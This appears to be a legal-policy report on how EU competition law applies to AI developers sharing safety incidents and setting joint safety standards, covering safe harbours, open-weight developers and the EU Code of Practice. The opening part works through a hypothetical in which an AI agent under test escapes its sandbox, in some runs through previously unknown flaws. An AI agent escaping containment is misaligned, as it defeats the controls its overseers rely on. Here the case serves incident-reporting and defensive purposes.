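| Model | Internal name and stage of training | Trustee |
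| Full record | Every action the agent took | Trustee |
| Success rate | Escaped in 3 of 200 runs | Trustee |
| Effort | Time and computing power used | Trustee |
| Launch plans | Planned date and any delay | Nobody |
| Other abilities | Scores on unrelated tests | Nobody |
| Development | Training method and future computing power | Nobody |
| Business | Prices, customers and cost of the repair | Nobody |
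| Advice to rivals | What A thinks B should do about its own launch | Nobody |

The last column covers only the exchange with competitors. A may have to give the AI Office some of the information it withholds from both B and the trustee.

B's clean team turns off the download tool and searches its records for similar escapes. It tells B's managers that testing will stop for two days because of a security fault, but does not forward the alert. If B's engineers have a question, they ask the trustee. They should call A directly only if the trustee would be too slow, and they should then discuss only the fields in the alert and write a short record of the call.

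A reports the breach to the AI Office within five days, even if it doubts that the Act covers the incident. The trustee later combines A's data with reports from other developers and publishes how often agents escape and by what methods. Once the sandbox is safe, A can publish its own account. The trustee deletes the full record when the developers no longer need it.

The alert B receives probably contains no commercially sensitive information, because it describes another company's software and a past event. If B guesses that A sent it, B learns only that A tests agents for hacking skills, which is unsurprising.

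### When an incident reveals a capability

The case is harder if the agent escapes the sandbox through a flaw that no human expert had found. Any honest account of the escape reveals that someone has an exceptionally good hacking agent. Few developers could have built one, so B may guess that the agent is A's and that A's next product will have the same ability.

If A reported the flaw without mentioning that an agent found it, B would repair the flaw but might keep trusting a sandbox that its own next agent could also escape. B needs one more sentence, telling it to assume that agents under test can find unknown flaws. That sentence reveals the minimum ability of A's agent, but not its reliability, running cost or commercial release date.

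As with the earlier warning about a dangerous pathogen, an authority might still object that A has disclosed a future product characteristic. A could reply that a vaguer warning would not prevent the next escape. A's argument seems stronger, particularly if every developer at risk receives the same warning.

B's reaction could raise more competition concerns than the warning itself. If B postpones a launch by a month, an authority may presume that B took account of what it learned from A. B should therefore test its own agent before deciding whether to delay. If that agent also escapes, the dated test results give B an independent reason for the delay. If B's agent passes but B waits because it now expects A's model to be late, B is using the warning to avoid competition.

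A clean team cannot solve this completely, because only senior managers can stop a large training run or postpone a launch. The team can give those managers B's own test results and a recommendation, but leave out the alert.

A could also publish the warning, so that customers and smaller developers learn of the danger at the same time as its rivals. But attackers would then know that the sandbox has a flaw before its maker has fixed it. A could instead tell the AI Office and let it warn developers in its own name. This would hide A's identity better, but it could take days if officials wanted to verify the report first. If other agents could exploit the flaw immediately, A would do better to send the short warning within the hour and give the full account of the agent's abilities only to the AI Office.

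## Conditions for industry-set AI safety standards

Developers need a common standard for recording incidents and test results before they can compare them. The European Commission defines a standardisation agreement as one that mainly aims to set technical or quality requirements that products, services or methods may meet. For AI, this could mean a test of a model's biological knowledge, the score at which a model needs extra safeguards, or a form for reporting accidents. The terms for using a quality mark also count as a standard. The Commission's Guidelines don't cover standards that public authorities set under their official powers, and sustainability standards are assessed under a separate legal test.

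### How standards help and harm competition

The Commission starts from a favourable view of standards because they can maintain quality and safety, make products work together and help customers compare them. For example, a little-known developer could show that its model is safe by passing the same test as Google's model. Without a common test, many customers would trust the better-known company.

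The law firm Bird & Bird nonetheless calls standardisation agreements cartel agreements "in essence", because competitors sit together and choose a technology that customers would otherwise have chosen. The European Commission sees three main dangers:

- Companies may use the meetings to exchange information about prices or product plans.
- A detailed standard may favour one technology and keep better ones off the market.
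- Some companies may get no access to the standard, or only on worse terms.

An AI safety standard can harm competition in the markets for AI models, for the technology in the standard, for standard-setting itself, and for testing and certification. A start-up that audits models could lose its business if a popular standard recognised only a rival auditor.

### The soft safe harbour

According to the Guidelines, a standardisation agreement generally does not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

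1. Participation in setting the standard is unrestricted.
2. The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
3. Nobody has to comply with it.
4. Everyone has effective access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

Lawyers sometimes call this a "soft" safe harbour. If an agreement misses a condition, the Commission does not presume that it restricts competition, but the companies have to assess it individually. They may not need the safe harbour if several voluntary standards compete effectively, since their own standard would then give them little market power.

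The 2011 guidelines contained the same four conditions, and Bird & Bird describes the 2023 changes as relatively limited. The most useful change for AI developers is probably the greater flexibility to restrict participation, which Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) highlights along with new guidance on patents and licence fees.

### Unrestricted participation

All competitors in the affected markets must be able to take part in choosing the standard, including in preparatory groups. If three developers drafted an AI standard in private and invited everyone else only to the final vote, they would not meet this condition. The standards body also needs objective, non-discriminatory rules for allocating votes and, where relevant, objective criteria for selecting technology.

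Participation is already disputed in AI. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reported.

Under the 2023 European Commission Guidelines, a limit on participation may be harmless, for instance, if:

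- several standards and standards bodies compete;
- the companies could not have adopted the standard without the limit, or probably would not have;
- the limit is temporary and meant to speed up the work, and all competitors can get involved at major milestones.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could try to rely on the exception for temporary limits on participation when they set up their Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They might spend three months on a first draft and then admit other developers, but they would have to admit them while the choice of tests was still open. They could also argue that nobody would discuss dangerous biology in a group of fifty companies, though they would need evidence that a smaller group was the only way to reach agreement.

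The Commission dealt with a similar problem in 1986 in the case of X/Open, a group of computer companies that restricted its membership. Outsiders could not influence the group's standards, learn from its technical discussions or start using a standard before its adoption. The Commission found that this restricted competition, but it exempted the agreement because admitting every willing company would have made the work difficult to manage and the group was prepared to release its results quickly.

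The Commission's case on IACS, the international association of ship classification societies, is closer to AI safety. These societies inspect ships and set technical rules for them. In 2009, IACS promised the Commission new membership criteria that removed unnecessary barriers but still admitted only technically competent societies. An AI standards body could similarly require members to have staff who can test for dangerous capabilities. A minimum revenue requirement would be much harder to justify. The body should also keep excluded companies informed and consult them, perhaps through a joint representative.

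### A transparent procedure

Stakeholders must be able to find out about planned, current and finished work in good time at each stage, so publishing the final document is not enough. If insiders learn in January that a new test will apply from June, they have five months to prepare their models, while a competitor that hears about it in May has only one month.

An AI standards body could publish its work plan, drafts and replies to comments. Some details would have to stay secret, but the body could announce that it was writing a test for pathogen design without revealing the questions. Members do not need to tell each other how their next models perform on the draft test, and if they do, the rules on information exchange apply.

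### No obligation to comply

Members must remain free to develop other standards and to sell products that do not follow the agreed one. In one of the Commission's examples, electronics manufacturers with substantial market shares agree on a standard for a successor to the DVD. The agreement is unlikely to restrict competition if the process is open and they can still make products that do not conform, but it probably does if they promise to make only products that conform.

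The example resembles a 1977 decision in which the Commission objected to an agreement about Philips's VCR system for video cassettes. Manufacturers that joined could not switch to another system, which excluded other, perhaps better, systems. The Commission thought cassettes and machines would have been compatible even if manufacturers had promised only to follow the standard whenever they made VCR equipment.

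### Effective access on FRAND terms

Companies need access to the specification and to any intellectual property required to follow it. Suppose developer A has patented a way of monitoring AI agents, and a standard requires that method. Once every developer has built the method into its products, A could demand a much higher fee or refuse to license the patent to a rival.

To prevent this, the standards body should require A to promise, before the standard is adopted, that it will license the patent to anyone on FRAND terms. The promise must be written, irrevocable and binding on anyone who later buys the patent. A can instead withdraw its technology from consideration, but only at an early stage. A must also disclose in good faith which of its rights the standard may involve. Since 2023 the disclosure should include at least the number of the patent or application. If that number is not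 yet public, A can declare that it probably has rights over the technology. Standards bodies that allow only royalty-free technology do not need such disclosures.

In a dispute, a reasonable fee depends on the economic value of the patented technology, not on how successful the chatbots using it are. A court might compare the fee with what the patent holder charged before the standard existed, or with the price of the next best method at that time. The standards body does not have to check the fees.

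For AI, access to the tests may matter more than access to patents. If the test questions are public, developers can train their models on them, which makes the scores unreliable. If only some developers know the questions, the others cannot prepare on equal terms. A reasonable solution would be to publish the method, the pass mark and some sample questions, and have an independent tester run the secret questions on every developer's model for the same fee.

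### When a standard restricts competition by object

A standard restricts competition by object if companies use it as part of a wider agreement to exclude competitors. The European Commission gives the example of a national manufacturers' association that sets a standard and presses third parties not to market products that do not meet it. Established producers would also break the law if they colluded to keep a new technology out of an existing standard. Makers of pre-insulated pipes similarly used standards to delay a technology that would have lowered prices.

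By analogy, frontier developers may publish a safety test and name the models that failed it, provided the results are accurate. Jointly asking app stores to remove those models would be much riskier.

Companies also may not use talks about licence fees to disguise price fixing. But a standards body can let each patent holder announce its maximum fee before the members choose a technology, because the members need to know what each option will cost.

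### Assessment by effect

If a standard fails to meet a condition but has no anti-competitive object, its legality depends on its likely effects. The Commission considers whether members can develop alternatives, who has access to the standard, who took part in setting it, how much of the market it is likely to cover, and whether it discriminates against anyone.

When it is unclear how many companies will adopt a new standard, the Commission can use the market shares of the companies that wrote it as an estimate, since they will probably follow it themselves. If A, B and C from the earlier example set a standard for AI models, they would account for 72% of revenue. A high share does not necessarily mean that the standard restricts competition, because a standard often works better the more companies use it. But the greater its likely impact, the more important it is to let everyone take part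 in setting it.

A standard's effect on competition also depends on its content. A common form for incident reports does not change the models, so it should cause little harm even if only a few companies designed it. A standard that prescribes how developers train their models affects the main product and leaves less room for innovation.

In one of the Commission's examples, a standards body writes a safety standard that a newcomer's product cannot meet, although the product performs just as well. The standard probably restricts competition and is unlikely to qualify for an exemption. An AI standard could have the same flaw if it required developers to monitor every conversation on their own servers, which is impossible for open-weight models that customers run themselves. The standard would carry less legal risk if it specified the result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, and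 let developers decide how to achieve it.

A restrictive standard can qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3) only if it covers no more than its purpose requires. If most of an industry follows the standard, the companies must also make sure outsiders have effective access to it, because otherwise the standard may eliminate competition.

### How the industry sets AI standards today

The Frontier Model Forum has a mandate to "identify best practices and support standards development". It draws on its member companies and outside experts, and has committed to publishing its findings, according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. Its technical reports read more like guidance than standards. The first, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), noted that developers used distinct methods to assess their models. By February 2026 every member had published its own safety framework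 that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk (the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum has gone further on capability thresholds, the points at which a model may need more testing or stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Forum, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risks, based on discussions among members and the wider biosafety community. Developers can share a view of when to examine a model more closely while each decides what to do next. Some members have also set thresholds at which they may pause development, but a joint promise to pause would raise the problems of an agreed slowdown.

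Members have not settled what to measure a model's risk against. With a fixed baseline, a developer keeps its safeguards whatever others do, which may put it at a disadvantage if they are less careful. With a changing baseline, it considers only the risk its model adds beyond that of models already available, so the whole industry may gradually accept more danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) suggests that harmonised practices could help. Developers can recommend a common baseline with fairly little legal risk under competition law. If they bound themselves to it, none of them could relax its safeguards in response to a less cautious rival, which is the purpose of a fixed baseline but also limits competition.

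OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that outside evaluators should disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which turns international standards into criteria that assessors can apply. The foundation's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and Siemens, and it invites others to join, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Creates the Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Specifications*. Nemko Digital, part of another founding member, stresses that meeting Appia's specifications is a technical result and confers no legal status.

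On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier models. The standards would cover how to measure the automation of AI research, when people must review automated research, and how to classify and report incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). OpenAI said they "would not be licenses" or a form of compulsory review, and that governments would decide whether to adopt them. It wanted the work to run through an American government centre and national industry bodies. Article 101 could apply to what companies agree in those industry bodies, even if a government later adopts the result.

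The table compares these efforts and the planned Standards Authority with the four conditions. The classification is inferred from public descriptions.

| Effort | Open participation | Transparent procedure | No obligation to comply | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's technical reports | No; members and outside experts | Partly; findings are public, access to drafts unknown | Yes; each member has its own framework | Reports are public; patent rules unknown |
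| Forum's biosafety threshold | Partly; members and biosafety experts | Partly; result is public, access to drafts unknown | Apparently | Threshold is public; access to tests unknown |
| Appia's specifications | Probably; voting rules unknown | Unknown | Apparently | Specifications are public; licence terms unknown |
| OpenAI's call | Consultation of open and closed developers proposed; votes unknown | Unknown | Yes, unless a government makes the standards compulsory | Unknown |
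| Standards Authority | Undecided | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Forum's limited membership probably does little harm while its reports only describe good practice. The limited membership would matter much more if the Standards Authority turned those reports into tests that customers expected every model to pass.

### The problem with voluntary safety standards

The safe harbour requires that every developer be free to ignore a standard. A video format can succeed even if some manufacturers ignore it, but a safety standard may fail if a single developer ignores it and releases a dangerous model. OpenAI seems to accept that voluntary standards have limits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to work on such standards with other developers "with or without government support", but argued that they should complement mandatory rules.

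Developers might not comply with a safety standard by themselves. Suppose a safety test costs €10 million per model. Passing it earns the developer an extra €6 million from customers who value safety, and prevents an expected €100 million of damage to people who are not its customers. The test is worthwhile for society, but the developer loses €4 million by running it.

Developers could create a standard that meets all four conditions and let any model that passes carry a public label. This is the safest design legally. The Commission accepts that such labels can spread a standard and reassure customers, although certification is a separate market that needs its own assessment. Ideally, several auditors could award the label. If only one could, the developers would have to justify the exclusivity, for instance by the auditor's start-up costs, and limit how long it lasts. The auditor's fee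 should also be proportionate to the cost of the test.

A label should work best for risks that customers bear themselves, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes their files. Customers have less reason to pay to protect strangers from a biological weapon. Governments could help by buying only labelled models. If this brought the developer in the example another €5 million, the developer would recover the cost of the test.

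**Mutual promises to comply.** Developers A, B and C could promise one another not to release any model that fails the test. None of them would then have to fear losing customers to a less careful rival in the group, but the agreement would fall outside the safe harbour. The Commission warns that binding members to make only compliant products greatly increases the risk of harm to competition, and could in some circumstances restrict competition by object.

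A minimum safety test may not count as a restriction by object, like the carmakers' minimum specifications for parts, because it does not tie anyone to one technology as the VCR agreement did. If the test still restricts competition by effect, the developers will need an exemption, which requires the restriction to be indispensable. The Commission considers that a binding standard is "in principle" not indispensable.

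The words "in principle" leave some room for argument. The developers could say that their standard, unlike a video format, is only beneficial if everyone follows it. An authority could reply that A, B and C cannot bind D anyway, and that they should try a label or ask for legislation first. The developers' case would be reasonable if they had already tried a voluntary standard and it had failed, and if the promise covered only the most serious dangers and ended once a law took effect. A promise to follow any rules a standards body might later adopt would be much harder to justify.

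On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord concerns independent audits and internal controls, and its commitments are "morally binding", as reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

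Article 101 can apply even though the accord is not legally binding, but a promise to hire an auditor does not by itself limit what a company can sell. The risk of a breach would rise if the control standards included a promise to withhold models that fail an audit.

Developers could avoid most of this risk by promising only to publish whether their models meet the standard and, if not, why. They would remain free not to follow it. A developer can also commit on its own to follow a standard whatever its rivals do, although it can later change its mind.

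**Requirements set by cloud providers or insurers.** Most developers need computing power, so a cloud provider could make passing the test a condition of its service. If it decides this independently, there is no agreement among the developers, though the rules on dominant companies may still apply. If the developers jointly ask cloud providers to refuse models that fail, their request is close to the Commission's example of a manufacturers' association that puts pressure on third parties.

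Cloud providers could also agree among themselves to require the test. A Dutch case about crane hire offers some guidance. In 1995 the Commission objected to a certification body's ban on certified firms using uncertified subcontractors. It suggested that such a ban might not restrict competition if the certification system was completely open, independent and transparent, and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems.

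Cloud providers would struggle to meet the independence requirement. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services, develop their own models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They could help write a test and then use it to refuse computing power to a competitor. The requirement would also affect developers unequally, since one with its own data centres could ignore it.

Insurers can leave developers more choice by charging more for untested models. In the example above, a developer would gain from running the test if the test reduced its premium by more than €4 million. A developer with a different but equally good test could try to persuade another insurer to accept it. Each insurer should set its own premiums, because an agreement on them would be price-fixing. If insurers adopt common contract terms, they should remain free to cover models that the terms exclude. The Commission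 warns that standard terms can otherwise limit customers' choice of which risks to cover.

Premiums reflect only the damage the insurer might have to pay for. If a policy is capped at €50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes €100 million of damage or €10 billion. A developer can also go without insurance unless the law requires it.

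## Effects of safety standards on open-weight and smaller developers

A safety test can become compulsory in practice if cloud providers or insurers insist on it. A developer that cannot pass or afford the test may then lose customers, even if its model is no more dangerous than its rivals'. Small developers and those that publish their models' weights are most at risk.

Any useful safety standard excludes some products, so exclusion alone does not make a standard unlawful. The European Commission gives the example of a safety standard that a newcomer could not meet. The standards body had drawn up the specifications "without any objective justification", although its own technical committee had recognised the newcomer's product as equivalent. Equivalence is harder to judge in AI. An open-weight model may match a hosted model in every test of ability and still be riskier, because its developer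 cannot recall it after release.

### How a standard can shut developers out

A test costs roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. The €10 million test from the earlier example would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of €10 billion, and 20% for one with revenue of €50 million. Open-weight developers also often release a model in several sizes to suit different hardware, and testing six sizes separately would cost €60 million. A standards body could require the full test only for the most capable size. But a fee that only covers the cost of testing is normally acceptable under the Guidelines, so competition law gives small developers little protection against a test that is both expensive and necessary.

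Other requirements suit only hosted models, which run on servers that the developer controls. The table lists three of these requirements, each with an alternative version that would exclude fewer developers.

| Requirement | Problem for an open-weight model | More neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | Customers run it on their own machines | Any company that offers the model as a public service monitors its use |
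| Withdraw access if a danger appears | Downloaded copies remain in use | Test more thoroughly beforehand and release the model in stages |
| Keep the weights secure | Publishing them breaks the rule by definition | Secure the weights of models that would be dangerous if published |

The neutral versions do not always protect the public equally well. A cloud company can monitor an open-weight model that it hosts, but a criminal who runs the same model privately will not report his own misuse.

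Certification can also become a bottleneck. If the only accredited auditor can test 20 models a year and the three largest developers book 15 places in advance, a newcomer might wait so long that its model is out of date before it is certified. First-come, first-served booking would not solve this, because large developers can plan and pay further ahead. The auditor could reserve some places for newcomers, or the standards body could accredit more auditors.

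Finally, a standards body may turn its members' existing practice into the minimum for everyone. If developers A, B and C already employ staff to review suspicious conversations around the clock, a rule requiring such staff costs them nothing. Developer D, which has no such staff, has to hire them or persuade the body that another method works. Thresholds that exempt less capable models can also help small developers, but the conflict arises when a small developer builds a model near the threshold.

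### The pipe cartel's norms

The European Commission's *Pre-Insulated Pipe Cartel* (1999) shows how established companies can use a quality norm against a new technology. The pipes carry hot water from a central plant to buildings. Løgstør, a Danish company with about 20% of the West European market, was the first to make them in a continuous process. Its pipes needed less foam and a thinner outer jacket, and it claimed to have cut costs by 15% to 20%. Competitors that still filled pipes one at a time insisted on the old norms for jackets and foam.

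ABB, the market leader with a share of about 40%, effectively controlled the industry's trade association. In July 1993 a senior ABB official warned that accepting continuous production would shrink the market by 10% to 15%, "and none of us will become richer". The official wanted ABB and Løgstør to control the work on standards together.

ABB was also preparing continuous pipes. It privately acknowledged that they would not meet the norms either, but the association's director was convinced that the big producers could get the norm changed if they all wanted to. Until its pipes were ready, ABB told its heating companies to speak against the process. In August 1994 the association recorded Løgstør's promise to stop selling non-standard pipes immediately.

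The cartel also tried to use the association against Powerpipe, a Swedish outsider with about 2% of the market. In 1995 Powerpipe won Germany's largest district-heating project in ten years with a bid of about DM 26 million, against DM 32 million from a consortium of cartel members. The members agreed to boycott the project and asked the association to check whether it could complain that the contract had gone to an unqualified company.

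The Commission fined ten producers a total of about 92 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), including 70 million for ABB. It fined Løgstør 8.9 million for belonging to the cartel, even though the cartel's standards had held back Løgstør's own invention. The producers had also fixed prices, rigged bids and divided up markets, so the fines do not show how severely the Commission would punish the misuse of a standard alone.

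ABB's internal documents made its motive unusually clear. In an AI case, similar evidence might be a message that a safety threshold will keep prices up, or a plan to relax the threshold once the members have their own open-weight model to sell.

### The failed complaint about cement

EMC Development, a Swedish company with a method for making "energetically modified" cement, had much weaker evidence. It complained to the Commission in 2002 that makers of ordinary Portland cement had formed a cartel and used a European standard to keep competitors out. National standards bodies had adopted the standard in 2000 through CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, at the request of the Commission and the European Free Trade Association.

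The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005, and the General Court upheld its decision five years later. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EMC Development AB v European Commission* (2011), which dismissed the company's appeal, the General Court had found that:

- EMC had not shown that the Commission was clearly wrong to consider the procedure open, non-discriminatory and transparent.
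- It had not done so for the Commission's view that the standard was not binding either.
- EMC had no evidence that the market had changed because of the standard.

EMC also argued that the law should presume that standards are illegal because they organise a market artificially. The Court of Justice replied that no rule of EU law presumes that harmonised standards are generally incompatible with competition law.

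An open-weight developer could easily run into the same difficulty, because a company with a new technology may have no earlier sales with which to prove a loss. Keeping emails from customers who turned the model down because it lacked a certificate would help, as would objecting while the standards body is still drafting. EMC argued before the General Court that nobody had invited it to make submissions to CEN, but the court rejected this argument because EMC had raised it too late.

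The courts reviewed the Commission's handling of a complaint, and the Commission had found it unnecessary to decide whether the cement standard prescribed ingredients or performance, so the judgments do not establish that the standard was well designed. EU construction law also provided for a separate technical approval of products that differed significantly from the standards. An AI standards body could similarly let a developer prove in another way that its model is safe.

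### Fra.bo and the power to certify

A private certifier can control a market even if its standards are formally voluntary. Fra.bo, an Italian company, sold copper pipe fittings in Germany. It lost its certificate from DVGW, a German standards and certification body, after DVGW added a test. DVGW was a private non-profit without German state funding, and public bodies had no decisive influence over its standards or certificates, as European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) explains.

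In *Case C‑171/11, Fra.bo SpA* (2012), the Court of Justice nevertheless found that DVGW "in reality held the power to regulate the entry into the German market" of such fittings, because German law treated certified products as compliant and fittings without a certificate were difficult to sell. DVGW therefore had to follow the EU rules on free movement of goods, which normally bind member states.

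The ruling concerned those rules, not Article 101. According to the European Law Blog, the Court also dealt only briefly with how such a body might justify a restriction. A private AI certifier might still have similar duties if a law treated models with its certificate as safe and customers refused all others. The precedent applies only by analogy, because a downloaded model may count as a service rather than as goods.

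### The dispute of September 2026

Several European companies suspected that American calls for slower AI development would protect the leading developers. The French developer Mistral said that "some incumbents" were using the moment to consolidate their position and push for regulation that favoured them (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Raphael Auphan of the Swiss software company Proton called the moves "totally self-serving".

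Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs objected that enforcing a gap between large laboratories and newcomers "on the basis of arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, wanted AI to accelerate but supported Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

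Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, described the proposals as "regulatory capture". He objected to a few large companies defining what counts as dangerous, choosing the inspectors and demanding an exemption from competition law. His criticism is the most legally relevant because it concerns who would control the standard.

The critics also have commercial interests. Mistral competes with the American developers, and Nvidia has a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, as Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust*. Nvidia would probably sell more chips if more companies ran open models themselves. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate the purchase, because Europe might come to depend on Nvidia's chips instead of a few companies' models.

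Loeve and colleagues report that Amodei's main argument for voluntary standards was that legislation takes time while AI advances quickly. That is a reason to act before governments do, but it does not show that the standards would be fair to smaller competitors. OpenAI's proposal to consult both open and closed developers addresses that concern more directly, although consultation gives developers less influence than a vote would.

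Neither the critics nor Amodei gave Loeve and colleagues an estimate of compliance costs. An estimate would be hard to produce because the developers had not yet agreed on a standard. To support a claim that the standard excludes it from the market, a small developer would need to separate the extra cost of the standard from the cost of tests it would run anyway. It should also separate one-off costs, such as building a testing team, from costs that recur with every model. A large company that calls the burden light should publish the same figures.

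### A test for justified exclusion

No authority has set out a test for AI standards that exclude competitors. The four questions below are inferred from the Guidelines, mainly their treatment of objective justification, indispensability and discrimination.

1. Is the risk real? The standards body should have evidence of a specific harm that the excluded models could cause.
2. Is the requirement tied to that risk? It should apply to the models that create the risk and to few others.
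3. Would a less exclusionary requirement work about as well?
4. Does the standard treat equal risks equally, including those from its authors' own models?

A standard that fails one of these questions is not automatically illegal, but it would be harder to defend under Article 101(3). The third question will probably cause the most disagreement. The European Commission says that technology-neutral standards can bring larger benefits in some circumstances, but it also accepts that a single technical solution is sometimes best, provided that the standard is non-discriminatory.

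### A limit on releasing weights

Suppose developers A, B and C sell only hosted models and lead a standards body, while developer D releases its weights. The body considers two rules. The first would ban the release of any model that scores above 60 on a general index of ability. The second would ban the release of models that substantially help untrained people make biological weapons, unless the developer shows that the released version does not.

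The first rule fails the test. Its index of general ability does not measure whether a model is dangerous or how dangerous it is, and a model may score highly because it translates and writes code well. If the threshold of 60 is just above the score of D's current model, an authority would want to know who chose it. Testing for specific dangers would exclude fewer models.

The second rule is much easier to justify, but doing so requires evidence such as the following invented trial of how often beginners complete a dangerous laboratory task.

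| What the beginners use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search engine only | 2% |
| D's model, hosted with safeguards | 3% |
| D's model, published and stripped of its safeguards | 20% |
| D's model, published after D removed dangerous biology from its training data | 3% |

The difference between 3% and 20% is a good reason to treat publication differently from hosting. The version in the last row appears to be a less exclusionary alternative, so D should be free to publish it. The body could reasonably require a safety margin, because someone may later find a way to restore the missing knowledge and D cannot recall the weights.

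The result also depends on which models are already available. If anyone can download another model that gives beginners a 19% success rate, banning D's model adds little protection and mainly drives away D's customers. The ban could still make sense if the other model were difficult to run, but the body would have to show that it is.

A single rule for all published weights would not treat the developers equally, because A, B and C never publish theirs and the rule would not affect them. Their hosted models should have to pass a comparable test with safeguards in place, and the test should include determined attempts to bypass those safeguards. If their weights without safeguards would be as dangerous as D's, A, B and C should also have to secure them against theft. D should be able to vote on the threshold and use the same test before release.

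If the second rule bound the body's members, they would probably also have to explain why a recommendation or a public label was not enough. D could ignore the rule by staying outside the body. If A, B and C then jointly pressed Hugging Face to remove D's model, their conduct could be treated as a restriction by object.

### When a company is dominant

Article 102 of the Treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, even if they have no agreement with competitors. It could apply if a dominant cloud provider set its own safety test and enforced it more strictly against rival models. A certifier that sells its services could also be dominant if developers had no realistic alternative. It might then break the law if it refused, without an objective reason, to test open-weight models.

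The article can also apply to patents. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the Court of Justice held that it can be an abuse for a company to promise to license a standard-essential patent on FRAND terms and then refuse. However, according to the European Commission, owning an essential patent does not create a presumption of market power. Developer D would first have to show that the standard matters so much to customers that the developer cannot compete without the patented method.

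## Legal status of the EU Code of Practice and harmonised AI standards

Public authorities have helped to produce some AI safety rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice. Their involvement protects developers from Article 101 only if the narrow exception for conduct that the law requires applies.

### Conduct that the law requires

The rule comes from a dispute about horse racing. In 1989 the British bookmaker Ladbroke complained to the Commission about PMU, an association of French racing companies that had exclusive betting rights under French law. The Commission rejected the complaint, and Ladbroke successfully challenged the rejection before the Court of First Instance in *Ladbroke Racing Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1995). The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 1997.

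The Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are not liable if legislation requires them to act anti-competitively or itself rules out all competition, but they are liable if it leaves them room to restrict competition through their own decisions.

The Court of Justice's *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003) shows how hard it can be to separate the two. In 1923 Italy created a consortium of match manufacturers, the CIF, and gave it the exclusive right to make and sell matches for the Italian market. A ministry set the price, and a committee divided production among the members. After a German manufacturer complained of difficulty selling its matches in Italy, the Italian competition authority sorted the consortium's conduct into three types. The right-hand column of the table below adds hypothetical AI equivalents.

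| Type of conduct | Example in the match industry | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Required by law | Belonging to the consortium before 1994 | Obeying a legal limit on the size of training runs |
| Made easier by law | Staying in after 1994, when the authority considered membership voluntary | Agreeing on a limit because a law invites developers to do so |
| The companies' own initiative | An agreement that kept Swedish Match from selling directly in Italy | A private agreement to keep a foreign developer out |

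The Court of Justice held that a competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to break Article 101. As Temple Lang (2004) explains, companies have no duty to disobey such a law before the authority's decision, and the authority cannot fine them for what they did before then. If a law merely encouraged the conduct, the authority can fine the companies, though it may reduce the fine for that reason.

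The match quotas are the closest parallel to AI developers' meetings with regulators. A state official chaired the quota committee, but its other four members represented the consortium and its companies. The authority found that the way they allocated production restricted competition more than the law itself did. The Court of Justice left it to the Italian court to decide whether the law had allowed the companies any real competition.

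Deutsche Telekom argued that the German telecoms regulator had approved its prices, but the Court of Justice upheld its fine in 2010 because the company could still have changed some of those prices itself. The European Commission cites this judgment in its Guidelines. By analogy, an AI developer could still be fined even if a regulator had seen its plans and raised no objection.

### How the Code of Practice came about

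The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Article 55 places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". According to Constantin, these duties include conducting and documenting adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks and protecting the model against cyberattacks.

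The Act describes these duties only in general terms, so Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that explain how to meet them. The AI Office can invite model providers to help draft a code, and civil society groups, academics and other experts can contribute.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led drafting of the current Code, which began in autumn 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on three drafts, and model providers also attended separate workshops. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate.

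The Code itself does not look like an agreement between developers, because independent experts wrote it. The Court of Justice took a similar view of German road haulage tariffs in *Reiff* (1993). The industry had proposed the experts who set the tariffs, but they took no orders from it and had to consider the public interest.

The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a standard form for documenting a model.
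- **Copyright** covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions not to collect their content.
- **Safety and Security** applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory has to write a safety framework, assess and reduce the risks of each model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

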